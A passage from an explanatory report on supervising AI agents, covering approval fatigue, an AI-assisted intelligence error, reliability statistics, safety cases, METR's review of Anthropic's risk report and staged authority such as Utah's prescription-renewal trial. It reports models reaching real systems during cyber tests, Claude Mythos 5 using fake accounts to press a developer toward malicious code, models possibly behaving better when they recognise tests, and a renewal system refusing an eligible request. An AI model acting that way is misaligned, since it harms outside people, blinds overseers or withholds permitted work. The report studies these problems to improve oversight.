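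Anthropic then measured how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

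Approval fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why testers missed 83% when they were fresh. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't care much about a test environment that wasn't their own project. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

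### The Chinese ship

An unchecked answer can pass through several people before anyone questions it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept it.

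The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarises the rest of CNN's account. An analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot used classified and public material and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

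CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says US Central Command did not immediately comment. The outline of the story is credible, but nobody has published the report or explained what prompted the closer look.

The chatbot only gave advice, so people made every decision. The analyst could have checked the answer against the manifest. The commanders had the power to stop the operation but saw no reason to, because the report looked like any other. Each additional person in the chain gave approval without adding independent information.

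Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, though ordinary carelessness would fit the known facts just as well. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see where the data came from.

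People did catch the error, which counts in favour of human checks. But they caught it only at the last moment, by examining where the claim came from. Keating contrasts the case with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged correctly that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning that didn't depend on the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles the system showed.

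A military that wants commanders to be able to do the same could require every report to mark claims that came from an AI system and link them to the original documents. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the services had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when selecting targets.

### One supervisor and twenty agents

Even a supervisor with good information can run out of time. The share of an hour that requests take up is

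number of agents × requests per agent per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose one person supervises twenty agents, each agent makes three requests an hour, and each request takes half a minute to handle. The supervisor is busy half the time. Then a disruption that affects all twenty agents, such as a bank failure, raises the rate to twelve requests an hour per agent.

| | Ordinary hour | During the disruption |
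|---|---|---|
| Requests from each agent | 3 | 12 |
| Requests in total | 60 | 240 |
| Work for the supervisor | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Unanswered after one hour | Almost none | 120 |

The supervisor now has twice as much work as one person can do. After an hour, a new request waits an hour for an answer. If the disruption then ends, the supervisor can answer only 60 old requests an hour on top of the new ones, so clearing the backlog takes two more hours.

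This assumes that the agents keep working and sending requests while they wait. If each one stops until it gets an answer, the queue cannot exceed twenty, but the agents spend half their time waiting. That may be harmless when agents are handling invoices, but it was not for the driverless taxis in San Francisco's blackout.

The supervisor can also keep up by deciding faster. To answer 240 requests an hour, they would have to spend 15 seconds on each instead of 30. The queue would stay short and the company's statistics would look fine, but the checks would get worse just when the agents were most likely to be wrong.

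A company should therefore choose the number of agents based on the workload in the busy hour. If it wants the supervisor to be busy no more than 70% of the time during the disruption, one person can oversee only seven agents. It could keep twenty if a second and third person can join within minutes, or if the software pauses the least urgent agents when the queue reaches a set length.

The right number also depends on the work. When people ask Search how many drones he can fly at once, he answers one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. He would count a task as harder for the agent if its operator has little attention to spare, such as a pilot flying a fighter at full speed who can give a command only every five minutes.

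### The argument over human approval

Besides supervisor fatigue, critics of routine approval can cite a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, which combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI alone was better than people, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

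Goh and colleagues found something similar that year when 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Anthropic's test with planted commands extends the argument from advice to approval. Its "auto mode" replaces the approval prompts with a classifier, a second program that checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

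Anthropic sells the product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also tested people and the classifier separately, so the combined figure assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way with a classifier in place. It found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions, but it looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and the users had chosen the mode themselves.

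Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm. This is more reliable where it's possible, because it works even if both the person and the classifier miss the attack.

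Defenders of human approval have a good reply to the MIT analysis, which is that people and AI together did better than either alone in experiments where people outperformed the AI. People can therefore help if they know something the system does not, as when a clerk remembers that a supplier never changes banks. The comparison with "the better of the two" also makes sense only if someone knows which is better, and nobody knows that for an action the agent has never taken before.

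A signature from someone who had no time to check doesn't meet the conditions for meaningful human control. This weakens another argument for approval, that it keeps someone accountable.

A stronger reply is that most of this evidence concerns average accuracy or frequent small decisions. A person who approves two drastic actions a week, with the original documents and an hour for each, has a different task from a tester clicking through fifty prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its study gives no reason to expect them to catch errors if the review is just another prompt.

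The evidence is strong enough to reject routine human approval as the main safeguard for frequent actions. Firm limits and an automatic check will usually protect a company better, without the risk of fatigue. Human approval is still worth having for rare, irreversible actions if the person has the time and means to check the facts independently. The company can measure whether a particular supervisor catches errors.

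### A drill with planted errors

Airports have long tested their staff this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener whether they caught it. Inspectors also try to smuggle items through in person. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results.

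A company could run a similar drill for the clerk who oversees its invoice agent:

1. List the errors that would do the most damage, such as a forged change of bank details. Confirm that a careful clerk could catch each one from the screen or with a phone call.
2. Make the planted requests harmless. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did nothing.
3. Hide the errors among many ordinary requests, and add some that are unusual but correct. Otherwise, a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
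4. Spread them over several weeks, including the end of a shift and an hour in which requests arrive at four times the usual rate.
5. Hand the clerk a half-finished task without warning, and time how long she takes to explain its state correctly and continue it by hand.
6. Have her stop the agent in mid-batch, and check the bank's records for payments that went out afterwards.
7. Record the share of errors she caught, the share of correct requests she stopped, and how long each decision took.

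The company should tell staff that drills take place, but not when. It should not punish individuals for a poor score, because the cause is often the number of agents or the design of the screen. The clerk needs fewer agents or more help if she misses errors mainly in the busy hour, but she probably lacks information or skill if she also misses them first thing in the morning.

Planted errors may also keep supervisors more attentive by making errors less rare. But a clerk who has seen ten planted forgeries may assume that a real one is another test, so she should handle every suspicious request as real until someone tells her otherwise.

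The company can use the share of errors the supervisor catches, instead of a guess, to calculate whether requiring her approval is worthwhile. If she catches only about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should decide what the agent may do as if nobody were checking.

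## How much evidence a grant of authority needs

A company that can't rely on a supervisor to catch an agent's mistakes has to know how often the agent makes them. An agent that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong would still handle 300 test invoices without an error about three times in four, so passing that test doesn't show that an agent never fails.

### What a clean record can show

Let p be the agent's true failure rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

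(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails | Time for the clean trials at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 475 | 3 days |
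| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4,750 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 47,500 | 300 days |

The company has to set the length of the test beforehand. If it repeats a 300-invoice test until the agent passes, the agent will pass eventually. An agent that fails on 1% of invoices has about a 5% chance of passing each test, and a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen. The company may repair a fault between tests, but it then has a different agent and must restart the count from zero.

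Counting failure-free trials is an impractical way to gather enough evidence when a failure could kill hundreds of people. In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the example of airliners, whose catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected while any aircraft of that type is in service, or about one per billion hours. An engineer who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing can predict at best an even chance that it will run for another n. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

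### How errors compound over a long task

If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and a task has fifty independent steps, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To finish the whole task 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.98% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that for a single kind of step takes about 15,000 clean trials. Running the whole task 300 times without a failure takes less testing and also exposes errors in how the steps fit together.

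The formula assumes that any slip makes the whole task fail. If the agent notices and corrects half of its slips, the success rate over fifty steps rises to about 78%. The formula can also overestimate the success rate, because an agent that misreads a supplier's name in the second step may get everything after that wrong.

### One right answer and sixteen

The best recent data on consistency come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, without tools. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get at least one answer right in sixteen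 attempts at a group, four per question, and how often it would get all sixteen right.

The last column below is a calculation of what the all-sixteen score would be if each model's errors fell at random.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 49% |
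| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when every answer has to be right. A buyer who compared only the usual accuracy scores would miss most of the difference.

All the models were more consistent than they would have been if their errors were random, because each tends to fail on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A tester therefore needs many different cases as well as several runs of each. Repeating the same invoice will expose occasional mistakes, but if the test leaves out a kind of invoice that the agent always gets wrong,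 the tester won't discover the problem, and a thief who does can exploit it every time.

Astra was also less consistent when it reasoned less before each answer, with its all-sixteen score falling from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that tests an agent at the highest reasoning setting and then lowers it to save money has not tested the agent it is using. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, so an agent that reads scanned invoices needs separate tests on scans.

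These percentages don't apply to ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody measured how often a person would get all sixteen tries right. On a single try at the original questions, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, slightly below the top twelve models on the full set.

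### Why the sums flatter the system

Real trials are rarely independent. If a tester makes 300 invoices by slightly altering ten originals thirty times each, they are worth far fewer than 300. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Kelly and colleagues found values of r between 0.09 and 0.20 for the leading models. If r is 0.2, the 300 invoices provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 7%.

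Test cases also differ from the cases that matter. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is forged and the agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But only about three of those invoices were forged, and three clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 63% on forgeries. The company has to count evidence separately for each kind of situation. Forgers will also change their methods once the agent is in use, and if the supplier updates the model, much of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

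The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

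A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour in it is poor evidence of what they would do at work. A company can reduce this problem by hiding test invoices among real ones, though it can't be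 sure that the agent won't spot them.

### The safety case

Test results alone aren't enough evidence, so engineers who build dangerous systems write a safety case. They start with a claim, such as "this autopilot is safe enough for passenger flights", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. They also give an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers then look for defeaters, doubts that would make the argument fail if true.

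Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, outline the work behind a safety case. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do in it, and look for hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm. They then write safety requirements, check that these deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished product meets the specification and the requirements. The safety case brings all of this together for whoever decides whether to let the system operate.

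Bloomfield and Rushby trace aviation failures to safety requirements that didn't cover the hazards, as when Boeing didn't deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that it met its safety requirements. A company can similarly miss a hazard if it tests thoroughly that an agent follows its instructions but doesn't ask what happens if the agent follows them based on false information.

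They also criticised the safety frameworks that AI companies had published by 2024. These relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and dealt with problems by adjusting the model itself. The critics compared such adjustments to "the fox guarding the henhouse" and preferred guards, which are simpler components outside the model that block dangerous actions.

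### A small case for an invoice agent

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay known suppliers up to $200 each without approval for three months. It expects 2,000 such payments a month and is willing to lose an average of $400 a month. At $200 each, the company can afford two wrong payments a month, or one in 1,000, so it needs at least 3,000 trials without a wrong payment. The bank refuses larger payments, payments to accounts not on file, and any payment that would bring the day's total above $20,000.

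| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong | 3,000 clean payments on varied invoices | The supplier changed the model after the first 2,000 |
| The agent can justify its payments | Tests that change one factor at a time, and a comparison with the bank's log | Its explanations are faithful for ordinary bills but not for disputed ones |
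| It recovers from surprises | Fault injection, and an emergency that the developers had not seen | One failure could cut off both the bank and the clerk it would ask for help |
| It works well with the clerks | A joint test in which clerks had to notice wrong payments and stop the rest | The clerks were less busy than they are at the end of the month |
| It cannot pay out more than $20,000 a day | The bank refused test payments above each limit | A manager can raise the limit without anyone else's consent |

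If the company can't answer a doubt, it should narrow the claim. For example, it could leave disputed bills to the clerks or suspend the agent in the last week of the month. It should take the most care with the last claim because, if that claim is true, the loss is limited even if all the others are wrong.

A safety case can also turn into paperwork that justifies a decision already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years. The person who looks for defeaters should therefore gain nothing if the case succeeds.

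### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic gave a real example in August 2026, when it argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the argument on eight claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have "strong covert capabilities", and very unlikely that they have severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive. If a model did have such misalignment, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists reasons the argument could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or might recognise tests more often.

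In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

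Limited ability carried more weight because it doesn't depend on knowing what a model is trying to do. If a model can't carry out a long plan without being caught or making a serious mistake, it probably can't cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. Evidence of good aims comes largely from tests that the model may recognise as tests. Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody notices. In the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months.

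An argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models improve, and it is getting harder to check. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, although it thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. That month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

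METR's October review was a fairly light check. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's, which should let later reviews test the evidence itself.

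Better access won't help much if the claims are too vague to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but an evaluator can't easily prove "somewhat likely" wrong. The claim that an invoice agent will make fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000 is much easier to refute.

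Companies that buy agents can also use the argument from limited ability, if they recheck it after every model upgrade. A payment limit enforced by the bank lasts longer, because even a more capable agent can't exceed it without getting around the bank's controls.

### How much must people understand before use?

Bloomfield and Rushby want near-complete understanding of the parts of a system that safety depends on before anyone uses the system. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because engineers develop a model's behaviour by experiment and can't explain why it works in each case. They would therefore trust the model as little as possible and rely instead on guards that engineers do understand. They contrast this with trying to show that the AI itself is trustworthy, and accept that many systems will need some of both.

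The opposing view is that some evidence comes only from use. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) gives Waymo as an example. The company began with safety drivers in a defined area of suburban Phoenix that had new roads and sunny weather, and collected data there that simulators couldn't provide. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If regulators had insisted that someone first explain the cars' neural networks, the cars would probably not be on the road, and more people would have been hurt.

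Waymo's record also shows how slowly trials produce evidence about the worst outcomes. By the rule of three, a company needs roughly 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its cars do no worse than American drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby say the public will expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than people. Showing that they are 100 times safer would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident.

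Trials also endanger people who never agreed to take part, such as the pedestrian in Tempe, where Uber relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Bloomfield and Rushby also accept evidence from use. They calculate that if engineers can justify 95% confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. A system that needs to run safely for 100,000 hours in its first year then needs only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and that year's experience can support the next year's use. But engineers may not be able to justify that initial confidence for a learned model. Without it, 1,000 payments without an error give only an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of errors.

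Understanding the software is not enough on its own either, since engineers could read every rule in MCAS.

It is more reasonable to require that people understand whatever limits the harm, even if they don't understand the model. An invoice agent can meet this requirement, because a bank's payment limit is simple and works whatever the agent does. Driverless cars can meet it only in part. A safety system that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them, which usually takes machine learning too. Trials of driverless cars therefore need low speeds, few cars and attentive people for much longer. Utah took a similar precaution when it had doctors approve the first AI prescription renewals.

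Before a trial starts, the company should know the most it could lose, how it would notice a failure, and which result would lead it to end the trial. An agent that can still delete the only backup of a database isn't ready for a trial.

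## Widening authority in stages

When an AI system is ready for a trial, its owner has to decide how much authority to give it at first. Owners usually start with none and add authority in stages, each with its own limits and test for moving to the next. An invoice agent, for example, could go through five stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What this reveals for the first time | What should permit the next stage |
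|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides on live invoices, but nobody sees its decisions | How often it is right on current, real cases | An error rate below a limit set beforehand, for each kind of invoice |
| Recommending | Advises a clerk, who decides and pays | How its advice changes the clerk's decisions | Clerks do better with it than without it, even counting the cases it gets wrong |
| Acting after approval | Prepares each payment and sends it once the clerk agrees | Whether it can carry out a decision correctly | Enough payments that needed no correction, and a stop control that works |
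| Acting alone within narrow limits | Pays known suppliers up to $200, and a clerk reviews every payment afterwards | How long an error lasts before anyone notices, and how outsiders react | Few enough errors, and staff who find and repair them in time |
| Acting more widely with sampled review | Pays larger bills, and a clerk reviews a sample | Rare errors, and failures that appear only at scale | Nothing further: the grant continues until it expires |

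Silent running takes few resources and can expose a bad system before anyone relies on it. In 2022, Kwong and colleagues at a children's hospital in Toronto described a silent trial of a model that used ultrasound scans to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. The model had scored 0.90 during development, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.50 on new patients, with its predictions hidden from the doctors. The team found that the patients' ages and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for this, the score rose to at least 0.85.

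The agent's decisions are hidden and can't influence anyone, so this stage also gives the fairest comparison between the agent and the clerks. If they disagree about an invoice, a third person should judge who was right without knowing which answer came from the agent. Silent running is less useful for long tasks, because each later step depends on what the clerk did earlier. If the agent would have phoned a supplier and the clerk didn't, nobody learns what the call would have changed.

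The joint test belongs in the recommending stage, because an accurate tool can still make people worse at their jobs, as it did with the nurses. The approval stage then tests whether the agent carries out actions correctly. For example, the agent may be right to pay a bill but pay it twice because the bank's system timed out.

During the approval stage, the company has to count the agent's errors before the clerks correct them. Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong and the clerks catch 60% of those. If the company counts only the errors that remain, it will see an error rate of 0.8% and may find that acceptable. Without the clerks, the rate would rise to 2%.

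Outsiders may also behave differently once the agent acts alone. A supplier who discovers that software pays any bill under $200 can split a doubtful $900 bill into five. Earlier stages would not have revealed this, because a clerk was still reading the bills. Other problems appear only at scale. Waymo's confirmation requests worked well until a blackout made hundreds of cars send them at once.

Some systems act too quickly for a person to approve each action, so they have to skip that stage. The owner of software that balances a power grid within milliseconds, for example, needs a much longer silent run, more simulation and tighter limits on the first live use.

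### Three proposals for clinics, aircraft and companies

A system first gets operational authority when it moves from acting after approval to acting alone. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call this step the "delegation boundary", one of two boundaries in their five-level scheme for medical AI. The examples below apply the levels to prescriptions.

| Level | Name | Example |
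|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor which drugs the patient takes |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a 90-day renewal |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order and sends it when the doctor confirms |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews listed drugs without asking about each patient |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages a patient's blood pressure for months, changing the treatment as readings change |

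The other boundary, between A1 and A2, is easier to overlook. At A2 the software starts preparing orders that are ready to release, and Liu and Liu require a person to give explicit, informed authorisation in each case first. The boundary matters because a doctor can release a finished order with a click, without even the brief thought that writing one would require.

A level applies to one action within one task and workflow, so a product can have several levels. Doctronic's software was at A2 for renewals while doctors approved each one, and would move to A3 when doctors stopped doing so. The company's health chatbot would be at A0 or A1 throughout.

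The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 is assistance, in which the system helps a pilot perceive or understand a situation (1A) or choose what to do (1B). Level 2 is teaming. At 2A, the system cooperates by doing a fixed share of the work under the pilot's direction. At 2B, it collaborates with the pilot on a shared goal, and the two can adjust the plan and the division of tasks as they go. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the system decides and acts by itself. A person can override it at 3A but not at 3B. The paper's detailed guidance covers only the first two levels.

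The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) instead of a ladder of authority levels. The ACAP is a written record that authorises one agent in one workflow. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its permitted and prohibited actions, the controls that enforce them, the evidence for release, monitoring, and sign-offs. A team completes the record in three phases (design, deployment and monitoring) and must finish the required sections and have them approved before entering the next phase.

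The team uses the same record when it widens an agent's permissions. The first release gets few permissions. To add more, the team must meet "promotion gates", thresholds that it wrote down during design, and obtain new sign-offs. The World Economic Forum wants this evidence to cover value as well as safety, for example by comparing the agent's results with human performance and with the cost of running it. It also says that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both agents' profiles allow. A purchasing agent with a $500 limit therefore can't spend $5,000 by asking a payment agent with a higher limit to do it.

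The three schemes pay unequal attention to the abilities that a system needs before it acts alone.

| | Clinical levels A0 to A4 | EASA's levels | ACAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The person approving an A2 action must be informed | Explanations that users can follow in the time they have, and others for developers and investigators | A log of actions and "decision traces" |
| Recovery | Withhold, downgrade or suspend actions when the conditions supporting them fail | Monitor whether the system is within its operating conditions and warn the user if not | Test with missing information and failed tools, and be able to pause the agent, revoke its access or shut it down safely |
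| Coordination | Controls for effective human review and for systems that interact | Clear division of tasks at 2A, shared awareness of the situation at 2B | Named roles, and escalation routes that people have practised |
| Gap | A level shows who authorises an action, not how well the system explains itself or recovers | No criteria for moving a system up a level | No numerical thresholds, and no release test of whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones |

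EASA is strongest on explanation and teaming, probably because aviation has had decades of accidents in which crews misunderstood their automation. But its levels describe how a system works with its users, and a flight involves other people too. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines an air taxi over a city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, communications are failing and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The decision could fall to the onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control. The AI's level doesn't settle which of them decides, so the grant of authority has to specify it.

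A company could combine the schemes by using the clinical levels to mark when approval stops, EASA's teaming requirements to design the displays, and an ACAP as the record. It would still have to add numerical criteria for promotion and a test of whether explanations are faithful. Liu and Liu caution that classifying a system does not establish that it is reliable, and that an independent party must still check whether different people would assign it the same level.

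### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a good test of staging because the plan is public and specifies numbers. The agreement covers only renewals of listed drugs. The company excluded controlled substances and injectable drugs, including some injectables for diabetes, but co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add drugs once the system has proved safe. Patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician.

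The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy divides the trial into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the order |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, referred cases each quarter, and overall performance and clinical outcomes each year |

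News reports differ on these numbers. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors sample only 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement supports neither figure, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary on Stanford Law School's website, also gives 250 patients in total. The office can amend the plan in writing, so practice may now differ from it.

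The plan starts at approval, without silent running, so the state has no comparison with doctors who decided unaided.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Under its terms, the trial moves to the next stage after 250 patients, whatever the doctors find, although the office can impose further safeguards. The state corrected this in a later agreement with Legion, another company that renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The software must also refer the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

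Doctronic would have failed the first of those tests, because the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors judged the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. That higher figure is biased in the software's favor, because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the score but not lower it. A fair check would also have sent the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

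Even on the generous count, in about one case in 33 neither doctor endorsed the renewal based on the information the software had gathered. Probably few of these renewals were dangerous. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the risk from the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

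The software also erred towards caution. When an Axios reporter in Salt Lake City asked it to renew a drug that was normally eligible, it refused and passed the request to a doctor. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

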